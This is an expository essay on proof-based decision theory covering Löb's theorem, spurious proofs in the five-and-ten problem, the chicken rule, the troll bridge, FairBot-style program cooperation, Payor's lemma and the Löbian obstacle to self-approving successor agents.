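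A = a → U = u.

When the search ends, it takes the action that it has paired with the largest u.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that the player will also take a second box containing $1,000. In Slepnev's version, the world program runs the agent twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Short proofs show that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box. It would do the same if the predictor used a differently written copy of the agent, provided the agent could prove that the copy always returns the same action as it does. This is the main reason for giving the agent its own source code.

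Slepnev argues that such an agent can consider alternatives even though its own code rules out every action but one. Only the theorem the agent acts on has to describe what really happens, and the agent makes the first half of that theorem true by taking the action. The agent also cannot prove two different utilities for an action it doesn't take. If it could, it could prove that it doesn't take the action, and so prove any utility for it, including one higher than that of the action it chose. It would then have taken the other action, which contradicts the assumption.

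A commenter on Slepnev's post uses probabilities to illustrate a gap in this argument. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. An adviser assigns 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, the utility is 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, the utility is 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both of the adviser's statements are then true, so checking for false statements could not expose the adviser.

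In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that proofs can mislead in this way. UDT is updateless decision theory, which these agents are meant to model. Slepnev's example is an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if the proof shows that some action is best. A malicious supplier can lead this agent to a bad action with a valid proof, so checking the proof more carefully would not help.

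### Five dollars or ten

The agent can also mislead itself. Suppose a householder puts a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill on the table and lets the robot take one. The robot wants as much money as possible, so U is 5 if it takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider a program that looks for a proof of

(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

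where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems safe, because the robot takes the smaller bill only if it has proved that doing so is better. But let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The robot can reason as follows.

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search will reach.
2. Then the robot finds it and, since 5 is greater than 0, takes the five. (From the robot's code)
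3. So A = 5 and U = 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The robot doesn't take the ten, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true as well.
5. So P is true.
6. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. (Conditional proof)
7. So P is true. (Löb's theorem)

These steps amount to a proof of P, so a robot that searches long enough finds such a proof and takes the five dollars. Everything it has proved is true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It is valid, but it exists only because finding it stops the robot from taking the ten dollars.

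The robot can derive step 6 from its own code because finding a proof of P makes it take the five, which makes P true. It could not do the same for "the stove is off", because finding a proof about the stove doesn't turn the knob. A common objection is that the argument confuses being provable with being true. That would be right if step 6 relied on the general reflection principle, but step 6 is about P alone.

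The program has no instruction to maximize anything. Its code only tells it to take the five if it finds a certain kind of proof. But a designer who had never heard of spurious proofs would probably expect it to pick the larger bill.

### Search order, proof length and self-knowledge

The argument depends on what the robot does when it finds a proof. Suppose the designer swaps the two bills in the code, so that the robot takes the ten if it finds a proof that the ten is better, and takes the five otherwise. The robot then finds an easy proof and takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant also discuss an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, whichever action that favors. If this agent tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because it can calculate both payoffs in a very short proof. But that proof is short only because the world program is simple. If working out the value of the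 ten takes a long calculation, a proof that calculates the payoffs has to include it, whereas a spurious proof can skip it and so may come first.

A self-driving car shows how arbitrary the result can be. The fast route would get the car to its destination at 1pm and the slow route at 2pm. The car's program lists every sentence of the form "If I take the fast route I arrive at s, and if I take the slow route I arrive at t", where s and t can each be 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. It shuffles the nine sentences and tries to prove them one at a time, allowing proofs of up to a million characters. When it proves one, it takes the route with the earlier time in that sentence.

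Suppose the shuffle puts "fast 3pm, slow 2pm" first. If this sentence has a proof, the car takes the slow route and arrives at 2pm, which makes the second half true. The first half is also true because the car doesn't take the fast route. By Löb's theorem the sentence therefore has a proof, and the passenger arrives an hour late. With the same map and logic, if the shuffle had put "fast 1pm, slow 2pm" first, the car would have proved that sentence from the map and taken the fast route.

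A spurious proof's prediction must be correct for the action it leads to, but it can be anything for the other actions. Suppose "fast 2pm, slow 1pm" comes first. A proof of it would send the car down the slow route, where it would arrive at 2pm and make the sentence false, so a sound system has no such proof.

The limit of a million characters doesn't necessarily protect the car, because the versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length apply if the limit is high enough. With a very low limit, the robot at the table would miss the spurious proof and take the ten by default. So this robot does worse with more time to think. Demski and Garrabrant stress that further thought or learning doesn't correct the error.

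The robot also needs to know its own code, since step 2 relies on it. The robot can avoid the problem by looking first for proofs that some action yields 10, then for proofs that some action yields 5, and so on, and acting on the first proof it finds. It then proves that taking the ten yields 10, and takes the ten. The robot can't be misled by a proof that taking the five yields 10. If it found one, it would take the five and get only 5, so a sound system has no such proof.

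### The chicken rule

The best-known remedy is a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, the agent checks for each action whether it can prove that it will not take that action. If it can, it takes the action immediately.

At the table, this rule makes the spurious argument fail. The robot can easily prove that taking the ten yields 10. If it could also prove P, which says that taking the ten yields 0, it could prove that it doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, and P would be false. So the robot can no longer show that P is true if provable. A robot with a sound logic never has to apply the rule, because proving that it won't take an action would make it take the action, and it would have proved something false.

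Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied proof-searching agents that know the order of their own search. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the work, summarizes it in *New report* (2014). If the order is simple, an algorithm can predict what such an agent will do, and playing chicken is the only way to guarantee the best behavior from such agents.

The search that starts with the highest utility in effect contains a chicken rule, although it doesn't state one. If the agent could prove that it will not take some action, it could also prove every conditional about that action, including the one that says the action yields the highest utility, and so it would normally take the action. This helps explain a comment on Garrabrant (2017), *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, that agents that can consult all the theorems of their logic at once don't need a separate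 chicken rule.

The rule has drawbacks. If the robot's axioms are inconsistent, it can prove that it will not take the first action on its list, and so it takes that action, however harmful it is. The robot also cannot know in advance what it will do, which could be awkward if later plans depend on the present choice. And a robot with limited time has to recognize the relevant proof in whatever form it appears, because it might fail to prove "I don't take the ten" but prove "I don't take the ten, and 1 + 1 = 2", and then use the longer sentence in a spurious proof.

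### Uncertainty and random exploration

Real machines are never certain what they will do, which is a reason to have the agent use probabilities. At first, this only changes the form of the problem. The probability of B given A is the probability of both A and B divided by the probability of A. If the robot is certain that it will not take the ten, its probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined.

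A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined but does not make it sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine somebody who almost always takes the left path. A cosmic ray could damage her circuits and send her right, but then she would be insane, and many other things would go wrong. So she expects the right path to be terrible and goes left. Her uncertainty lets her estimate the value of going right, but that estimate is based on the effects of brain damage, not on the path itself. They add that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between five and ten dollars can still use the usual spurious argument within that 95%.

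Experience doesn't necessarily correct the estimate either. Garrabrant considers an agent that gets its expectations from a logical inductor, a procedure that sets probabilities for mathematical claims through a kind of betting market. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the ten, and the bet is void if the agent takes the five. The agent trusts the market's price and takes the five, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bet in the next round.

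The obvious fix is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever outcome it expects. The trader then loses money whenever the agent explores by taking the ten, and the agent eventually takes the ten in nearly every round. However, an agent that makes many decisions may not survive this exploration. A robot that tries every action once in a thousand decisions will eventually lock itself outside or switch itself off.

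Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem is that an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken deliberately. Suppose the robot keeps the bill it takes and also receives $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the five. The predictor knows as much as the robot does, so it can't tell in advance when the robot will explore.

| What the robot usually does | Money from the five | Money from the ten |
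|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | about $105 | about $110, in a round of exploration |
| Takes the ten | about $5, in a round of exploration | about $10 |

In both rows, the robot finds from experience that the ten is worth $5 more, so it learns to take the ten and ends up with about $10 a round. If it had settled on the five, it would have got about $105. By exploring, the robot learns what happens when it acts out of character, but it needs to know what would happen if its character were different. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point with an applicant for a job as a security guard. An interviewer who is an excellent judge of character may not foresee a single random theft, but would never hire an applicant who steals as a matter of policy.

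### Cutting the link between an action and its reasons

The choice between five and ten dollars is easy for an agent that ignores its own code. It can treat its action as a blank in the world program, fill the blank first with 5 and then with 10, and compare the results. This produces no spurious proofs, because the agent never reasons about why it would take either bill.

The drawback appears in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor uses a separate copy of the agent, and the agent fills in the blank only where it makes its own choice. It then treats the prediction as fixed, so taking both boxes always seems to be worth $1,000 more. The agent takes both, the copy has done the same, and the closed box is empty. Slepnev's agent would have left with $1,000,000. The designer could mark every place where a copy occurs, but doing so already solves the hardest part of the problem. Demski and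 Garrabrant observe that anyone who describes a decision problem from outside has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, but an agent that is part of the world doesn't start with that division.

Designers would therefore like a way of reasoning about actions that accounts for copies and predictors but does not let the agent infer that an action is bad from the fact that the agent doesn't take it. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened "counterfactuals". The ones needed here are unusual because they can concern logical impossibilities. If the robot's code makes it take the five, then "the robot takes the ten" contradicts a mathematical fact about that code. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most accounts of counterfactuals don't cover such cases.

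### The troll bridge

The chicken rule and exploration stop an agent from treating any action as impossible, but a different Löbian argument can still mislead it. Demski (2019) gives an example in *Troll Bridge* and credits its results to Sam Eisenstat. For the agent, crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 and staying on the near side of the river is worth 0. A troll under the bridge blows it up, with a utility of −10, if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the first version, this means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent.

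Eisenstat's own presentation, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll. The agent gets 10 from action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if not, and it gets 5 from action 2. It takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. Suppose it takes action 1. Then such a proof exists, and Peano arithmetic can verify that an agent with this proof takes action 1. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that the agent gets 10, which implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. So if the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic is inconsistent and the agent gets 0. The agent can follow this argument too, so it takes action 2.

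Demski doesn't object to the decision in this version. An agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would have exploded. In his second version the agent weighs probabilities, and the decision itself looks wrong. The agent assigns probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and follows these rules:

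- If the probability that it crosses is 0, it crosses. If the probability that it stays is 0, it stays. (This is the chicken rule.)
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected utility, and stays if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let B be the sentence "If the agent crosses, the utility is −10".

1. Suppose B has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
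2. Since B has a proof, the agent cannot have expected crossing to be better than staying, which is worth 0.
3. So it crossed because of the chicken rule.
4. So the troll blew up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
5. Therefore, if B has a proof, then B is true. (Conditional proof, used twice)
6. So B is true. (Löb's theorem)

The agent finds this proof and doesn't cross. It would stay even if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and it were almost certain that its logic was consistent. The value of crossing would then be almost 10 by an ordinary risk calculation, but the agent never makes that calculation because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion. Yet if it had crossed because it expected to gain by crossing, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

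Exploration doesn't help if the troll also counts random crossings as dumb. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent based on a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then discover the Löbian argument and stop. He regards exploration as closely related to the chicken rule, since both force the agent to take actions it would otherwise rule out. The rule "if the probability of an action is below ε, take it" is in between the two.

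A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning might also fail to cross, because the troll punishes each of its random attempts. But if it starts out expecting the bridge to be good, it crosses deliberately and keeps crossing. Demski therefore doesn't count its failure as a troll bridge problem. The logical agent refuses to cross no matter what it expected at first.

### Does every attitude towards such proofs have its own pitfall?

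*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) combines these results into a dilemma about how an agent would respond to a proof that it will take a certain action. If the agent would go along with the proof, then a proof that it takes the action would imply that it does. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and somebody could use it to make the agent do almost anything. If the agent would defy the proof, it avoids this problem but becomes vulnerable to the troll bridge.

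The first half of the dilemma assumes more than it seems to. Löb's theorem requires that if a proof exists, the agent takes the action. An agent that goes along with any proof it sees meets this condition only if it is certain to see a proof whenever one exists. In the discussion of *pitfalls with proofs*, a later post by Casper, a critic objects that the sentence to be proved must then be about what the agent does when shown that very proof. Casper replies that he deliberately gave only a sketch and would specify the notion of provability in a full version. Slepnev's malicious proof supplier and the robot that searches for long enough are both ways to fill in the sketch. But an agent that never looks for such proofs, and ignores those that others offer, does not meet the theorem's condition.

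Giving the agent two such proofs also cannot make it do two incompatible things. Casper notes that an agent that knows the actions are incompatible will not go along with a second proof after the first. The order in which the proofs arrive therefore decides what the agent does, as the shuffle did for the car.

The second half of the dilemma also assumes, as Casper states, that the agent has what he calls an inferential theory of counterfactuals, on which its expectations about an action must agree with what it can infer from assuming it takes that action. Following a 2021 essay by Demski, he describes a "subjective" theory that drops this requirement. The agent can then suppose that B has a proof and still expect, counterfactually, that crossing would go well. If it crosses in that hypothetical situation, it does so because it expects to gain, and the troll does nothing. Step 2 of the argument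 therefore fails, so there is no Löbian proof and the agent can cross.

So defying proofs about oneself leads to the troll bridge only for agents that judge actions by what they can infer from taking them. For those agents, Casper's dilemma seems right, but its two halves are not equally serious. Spurious proofs can arise in a choice between two bills or two roads, while the troll bridge requires somebody who can read the agent's reasoning and punishes one particular feature of it. Demski says that such cases are not high on his list of concerns and that they are useful for testing theories of counterfactuals. He also thinks that dropping the chicken rule because of the troll bridge would be a mistake, since the much more common spurious proofs would then return.

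### Disagreements about counterfactuals

Some readers of Demski's post doubt that the agent at the bridge is making a mistake. One of them restates the first version roughly like this: if I crossed, I would have proved that I am consistent, so I would be inconsistent and the bridge would explode, so I had better not cross. Demski agrees that this doesn't sound obviously mad. He compares it with the reasoning of a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger leads to checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger and that poor players would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. Her only reason to think the move is poor is that she expects to play badly after it, but she would play badly only if the move were poor.

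The discussion led Demski to narrow his claim. He accepts that if a player has independent evidence that a move is typical of her bad days, she can reasonably expect to play worse after making it. He also allows that an agent that acts only on proof may be in a similar position, because it would cross only with a proof that it cannot have. He still thinks an agent that weighs probabilities reasons in a circle, because it has no independent reason to regard crossing as dumb.

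Another commenter suggests that the agent is reasoning from the wrong point of view. Somebody who knows its code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion. On this view, though, the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause, and stepping onto a bridge doesn't cause arithmetic to be inconsistent. This fits the troll bridge well, but if only effects count, it is hard to explain why the agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem, where its choice doesn't cause the earlier prediction.

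It is also unclear whether the subjective theory solves the problem or only avoids one kind of troll. A commenter proposes a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses despite a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The Löbian argument then works against every agent, however it thinks about counterfactuals. Demski replies that this example presupposes that agents ought to follow such proofs. The case also shouldn't count against the theory because this bridge really is dangerous, so an agent that stays off it makes no mistake. The bridge explodes under anyone who crosses it if there is a proof that it will, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

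The subjective theory doesn't require an agent's counterfactual expectations to follow from what it can infer, but it leaves open where they should come from instead. An agent could therefore still expect to get nothing from the ten-dollar bill. An earlier idea was to judge the consequences of an action by how short their proofs are, but Eisenstat designed his example as an argument against this.

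Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, only ones that agents invent. They don't think this would solve the problem, because people evidently do something that works. A person who knows she will take the ten may have absurd ideas about taking the five, for instance that she would have to be blind, but these ideas are harmless because she still expects the five to be worse. A robot that has found a spurious proof has equally absurd ideas about taking the ten, and they prevent it from learning that the ten is better.

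## Whether self-fulfilling proofs are a fault or a resource

A program that acts on proofs can make a sentence true by proving it. This is how the robot at the table took five dollars instead of ten. The same mechanism can also let two programs cooperate when they otherwise wouldn't.

### Two programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose the kitchen robot and the garden robot must each decide, once, whether to clean the other's camera lens. Cleaning lowers a robot's own utility by 1 unit and raises the other robot's by 2. If neither cleans, each ends up with 1. In the table, the kitchen robot's result comes first.

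| | Garden robot cleans | Garden robot doesn't clean |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen robot cleans | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Kitchen robot doesn't clean | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each robot gets 1 more by not cleaning, whatever the other does. So if each considers only its own payoff, both lenses stay dirty and each robot gets 1, when both could have had 2 by cleaning. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the two actions "cooperating" (here, cleaning) and "defecting" (not cleaning).

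The situation changes if each robot can read the other's source code before deciding. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium for this case as a pair of programs where neither designer could do better by submitting a different one. His example was a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate, and a designer who replaced one copy with a defecting program would get 1 instead of 2. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that this equilibrium is fragile, because if somebody adds a comment to one copy's code, the other copy defects against it.

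FairBot, a program defined in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), doesn't need the codes to match. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof that the other cooperates and neither has an instruction to go first. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, all of them at first either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

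In fact, both FairBots cooperate. Write A for "the kitchen robot cooperates" and B for "the garden robot cooperates".

1. □B → A, and □A → B. (From the two programs)
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof that both cooperate yields a proof about each)
3. □(A and B) → (A and B). (From steps 1 and 2)
4. A and B. (Löb's theorem)

Löb's theorem shows that there are proofs for the robots to find. If there were none, the code alone would also be consistent with both robots defecting. The statement "Both robots cooperate" resembles the provability goal, but FairBot's code connects the proof to an action, so the robots clean two lenses.

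No program can exploit a FairBot. If the kitchen robot cooperates, it has found a proof that the garden robot cooperates, and since Peano arithmetic is sound, the garden robot does cooperate, whatever program it runs. So no program can get 3 by defecting against a cooperating FairBot. The most it can get is 2, which a second FairBot already gets, so two FairBots are in program equilibrium. Their designers can use different programming languages and even different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common one that is strong enough for the argument.

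### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as defined can't run on a computer, because if the other program defects, the search for a proof never ends. A real program has to stop at some limit, for example after checking every proof of up to k characters. The derivation above then fails as it stands, because a proof of A that starts from a proof of "A and B" is slightly longer than that proof and may exceed the limit.

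Critch repaired the argument with a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Write □ₖp for "p has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a sentence about the number k. In the simplest case, the theorem states that if the system proves

for every k, □ₖp(k) → p(k),

then there is a threshold such that the system proves p(k) for every k above it. Now let p(k) be "two FairBots with limit k cooperate with each other". The condition follows from FairBot's code, so they do cooperate if k is large enough.

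The proof fits within the limit because the system has to prove the general statement only once, in a fixed number of characters. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the number itself, which takes about log₂ k binary digits. Even for k = 10¹⁰⁰, this is only 333 digits.

Critch makes four assumptions about the formal system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols.
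- It allows abbreviations, so that a long expression has to appear in full only once.
- If a sentence has a proof of n characters, the system can prove this fact in at most E(n) characters, where E doesn't grow too fast.

For the last assumption, Critch estimated, but didn't prove, that E(n) could be proportional to n in practical systems. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, chose a concrete system and proved a weaker bound that grows like the sixteenth power of n. This bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k. But ignoring constants, k stays above (log₂ k)¹⁶ only once k exceeds about 10³³, so the guarantee may hold only for limits too large for any computer to search. The true threshold could be much lower.

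Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines, of which about 96,000 prove the bound on E. AI agents wrote most of the code, which doesn't weaken the proofs because Lean checks them the same way whoever wrote them. Readers still have to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should.

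These results answer the objection that cooperation by Löb's theorem needs unlimited computation, because a finite limit is enough. But the search can still take a long time, since the time needed to try every string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two such programs would cooperate in a fraction of a second if a designer put the right proof first. They conjecture that a version with a better search method could run on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs do by proving theorems about them, since running the full searches would be impractical.

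Critch's result also covers pairs of different programs. Roughly, if each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, both cooperate, provided that their proof-search limits are large enough and grow with the length of the other's code. A program therefore benefits from having code that others can analyze. If its code is hard to analyze, the other program might defect against it even though it cooperates, because the other program couldn't find the proof within its limit.

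### Payor's lemma

James Payor, who works on models of proof in which Löb's theorem doesn't hold, finds this account of cooperation unsatisfying as a model of choice. He would like each program to recognize that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it. He proposes instead that a program cooperate when it can prove that the others would cooperate if it did.

The approach rests on a lemma by James Payor, which Critch presented in a 2023 post, *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. The lemma is that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x.

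1. x → (□x → x). (True in classical logic for any x)
2. □x → □(□x → x). (Necessitation and distribution, from step 1)
3. □(□x → x) → x. (The assumption of the lemma)
4. □x → x. (From steps 2 and 3)
5. □(□x → x). (Necessitation, from step 4)
6. x. (Modus ponens, from steps 3 and 5)

This proof needs neither introspection nor a constructed self-referential sentence like the one in the proof of Löb's theorem. In applications, the programs supply the self-reference. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it proves □x → x. Then if every member finds this proof, everyone cooperates. This conditional is what the lemma assumes, so it follows that everyone does cooperate. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy". On this reading, a group is trustworthy if its members cooperate once they have verified that it is.

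A reader of Critch's post noticed a possible loophole. The conditional □x → x is also true if x has no proof, so a member might cooperate merely because it had proved that x is unprovable. Payor answered that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove that x is unprovable. The answer is less simple when proofs are limited in length, because a system can prove that a sentence has no proof of up to k characters.

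If Löb's theorem holds in the system, □(□x → x) is equivalent to □x, so the new programs cooperate in exactly the same cases as programs that look for a proof of x. This fits Payor's later note in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* that his constructions may be closer to Löb's theorem than he first thought. Payor's lemma still has a shorter proof than Löb's theorem, and it could be more useful where the theorem is unavailable. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes cooperation based on Löb's theorem as very fragile, because a small difference in the strength of two programs' formal systems can decide whether they cooperate. It predicts that Payor's lemma will be easier to extend to agents that reason with probabilities.

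Self-fulfilling proofs can work even for programs that act at random. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it proves that the other program cooperates with probability at least q. With q = 0.95, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time. But their proofs are still certain, and an agent that is unsure whether to trust its own logic is harder to deal with.

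### What separates the lenses from the five dollars

Löb's theorem is why the robots clean each other's lenses and also why the robot at the table takes the smaller bill. One explanation for the different outcomes is that FairBot's designer chose which sentence would become self-fulfilling. This accounts for one difference between FairBot and the self-driving car, whose route depended on the order in which it tried its sentences. FairBot tries to prove only one sentence, so the order of its search affects how long it takes but not what it does.

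Choosing the sentence in advance isn't enough, because the robot at the table would still have proved the spurious comparison and taken the five if it had searched only for that proof. Critch and colleagues describe four programs that each search for a proof of one sentence. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") is FairBot with a limit, and CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection") is its mirror image. The names of the other two abbreviate "Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation" and "Defect If My Cooperation Implies Defection". The outcomes in the table hold for large limits.

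| Program | Sentence it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | Against itself | Against a program that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | The other cooperates | Cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot | The other defects | Defects | Both defect | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, the other cooperates | Cooperates | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | If I cooperate, the other defects | Defects | Both defect | Only DIMCID defects |

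Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though each cooperates when in doubt and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. A proof that they both defect would make them both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Neither makes a mistake in its reasoning, since each correctly predicts that the other will defect, and defecting then yields 1 rather than 0. The problem is that their designer made defection, instead of cooperation, depend on a proof.

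Critch and colleagues suggest that before companies or other institutions let each other inspect their inner workings, they should adopt a policy of cooperating once they know that the other side will. Barasz and colleagues, however, don't think it is straightforward to apply such theorems to governments or corporations.

DIMCID fails in the same way as the robot at the table. Let p be "DIMCID defects". A proof of p also yields a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the other defects", because the "if" part is false. DIMCID would find this second proof and defect. So if p has a proof, p is true, and by Löb's theorem DIMCID does defect. The argument doesn't use the other program's code, so DIMCID defects against everyone. Critch and colleagues had included its game against a program that always cooperates as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer, which Duclaux and colleagues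 proved wrong.

CIMCIC also relies on a conditional, but when it finds a proof, it takes the action described in the conditional's first half. That half is then true, and since the proof system is sound, the second half is true as well. When DIMCID finds a proof, it does the opposite of what the first half describes, so the conditional doesn't show what would have happened if it had cooperated. The same is true of the conditional "if the robot takes the ten, it gets nothing".

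This suggests a better test than whether the designer chose the sentence. A proof can mislead an agent if its conclusion depends on a conditional about an action that the proof stops the agent from taking. The robot that looked first for a proof that some action yields 10 avoids this, because it then takes that action. DupocBot avoids it too, because its sentence has no "if" clause. CupodBot passes the test but still does badly against itself, so the designer also has to ask whether the self-fulfilling outcome is a good one.

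### Programs that depend on failed searches

Löb's theorem can show that a proof search succeeds, but some outcomes depend on a search failing, and these are harder to work out. Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are mirror images, but the proof system might not treat "cooperate" and "defect" alike. If it used a longer code for one of them, for instance, a proof could fit within the length limit while its mirror image did not.

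Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a system that treats the two actions alike. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra names, one for each action, and an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two names throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length.

DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates if and only if CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects. If both found their proofs, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. So neither finds a proof. Whatever the limit, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. CupodBot does cooperate, but DupocBot can't find a proof of this within its limit.

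Failed searches also complicate an attempt to improve FairBot. FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw. They compare such a program to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't. Nobody would repay the virus by spreading it to friends. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, defects against programs that always cooperate, and is as safe from exploitation as FairBot.

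The second check needs a stronger formal system. Against a program that always defects, FairBot defects because its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that such a search fails without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore makes this check in a system with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If it made both checks in Peano arithmetic, two PrudentBots would not cooperate, which supports the complaint that this kind of cooperation is fragile.

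Even PrudentBot isn't the best program against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. PrudentBot doesn't, so TrollBot defects against it. More generally, for any two programs in this family that behave differently, a third one cooperates with the first and defects against the second.

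When proofs are limited in length, moving to a stronger system no longer solves PrudentBot's problem. Duclaux and colleagues show that two PrudentBots with a large length limit k cooperate only if their system can prove, in about k characters, that it has no contradiction about k characters long. Whether it can is an open problem, and if it can't, both defect.

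## Whether an agent may trust its own verdicts over time

Two programs that play a single Prisoner's Dilemma rely on each other's proofs only once, but a robot that looks after a house for years has to rely every day on proofs it hasn't found yet. Much of what it does on Monday makes sense only if it will act sensibly on Tuesday, and it may also install an improved version of its own program overnight. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff asked when such a robot can approve its successor, meaning the program that will be in charge next, even if that is its own program unchanged. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their paper, calls agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

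### What the agent has to prove

Let G be the goal "The house never burns down". Suppose the robot takes an action only after proving that G holds if it takes that action, and that, for simplicity, it always finds such an action. On Monday it considers action h, which is to leave its program as it is and go to its charger. To take h, it must first prove h → G. We write b for the statement "Tuesday's robot takes action b".

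1. If h, then Tuesday's robot takes one of the actions open to it.
2. For each action b, b → □(b → G). (From the robot's code)
3. For each action b, □(b → G) → (b → G). (Reflection principle)
4. So for each action b, b → G. (From steps 2 and 3)
5. So h → G. (From steps 1 and 4)

The problem is step 3, which has the form □P → P, with b → G in place of P. By Löb's theorem, Monday's robot can prove it only if it can already prove b → G. For every action open to Tuesday's robot, including putting a towel in the toaster, it would therefore need a separate proof that the action is harmless or that Tuesday's robot won't take it. The Löbian obstacle is that Monday's robot can't infer that Tuesday's robot will act safely from the fact that it will check its actions by exactly the same standard.

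The robot could get around the obstacle by predicting exactly what its successor will do, but that would leave the successor nothing to decide, and a robot can't predict every move of a successor that reasons better than it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls this requirement the Vingean principle.

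The obstacle also affects agents that compare expected utilities. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a safe default action and an untrusted program that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggested action if it can verify an accompanying proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. Otherwise it takes the default. Its designers can argue that this agent does at least as well as the default, because they believe that whatever its formal system proves is true. The agent can't use the same argument to approve a copy of itself, because it can't prove that its own system is sound.

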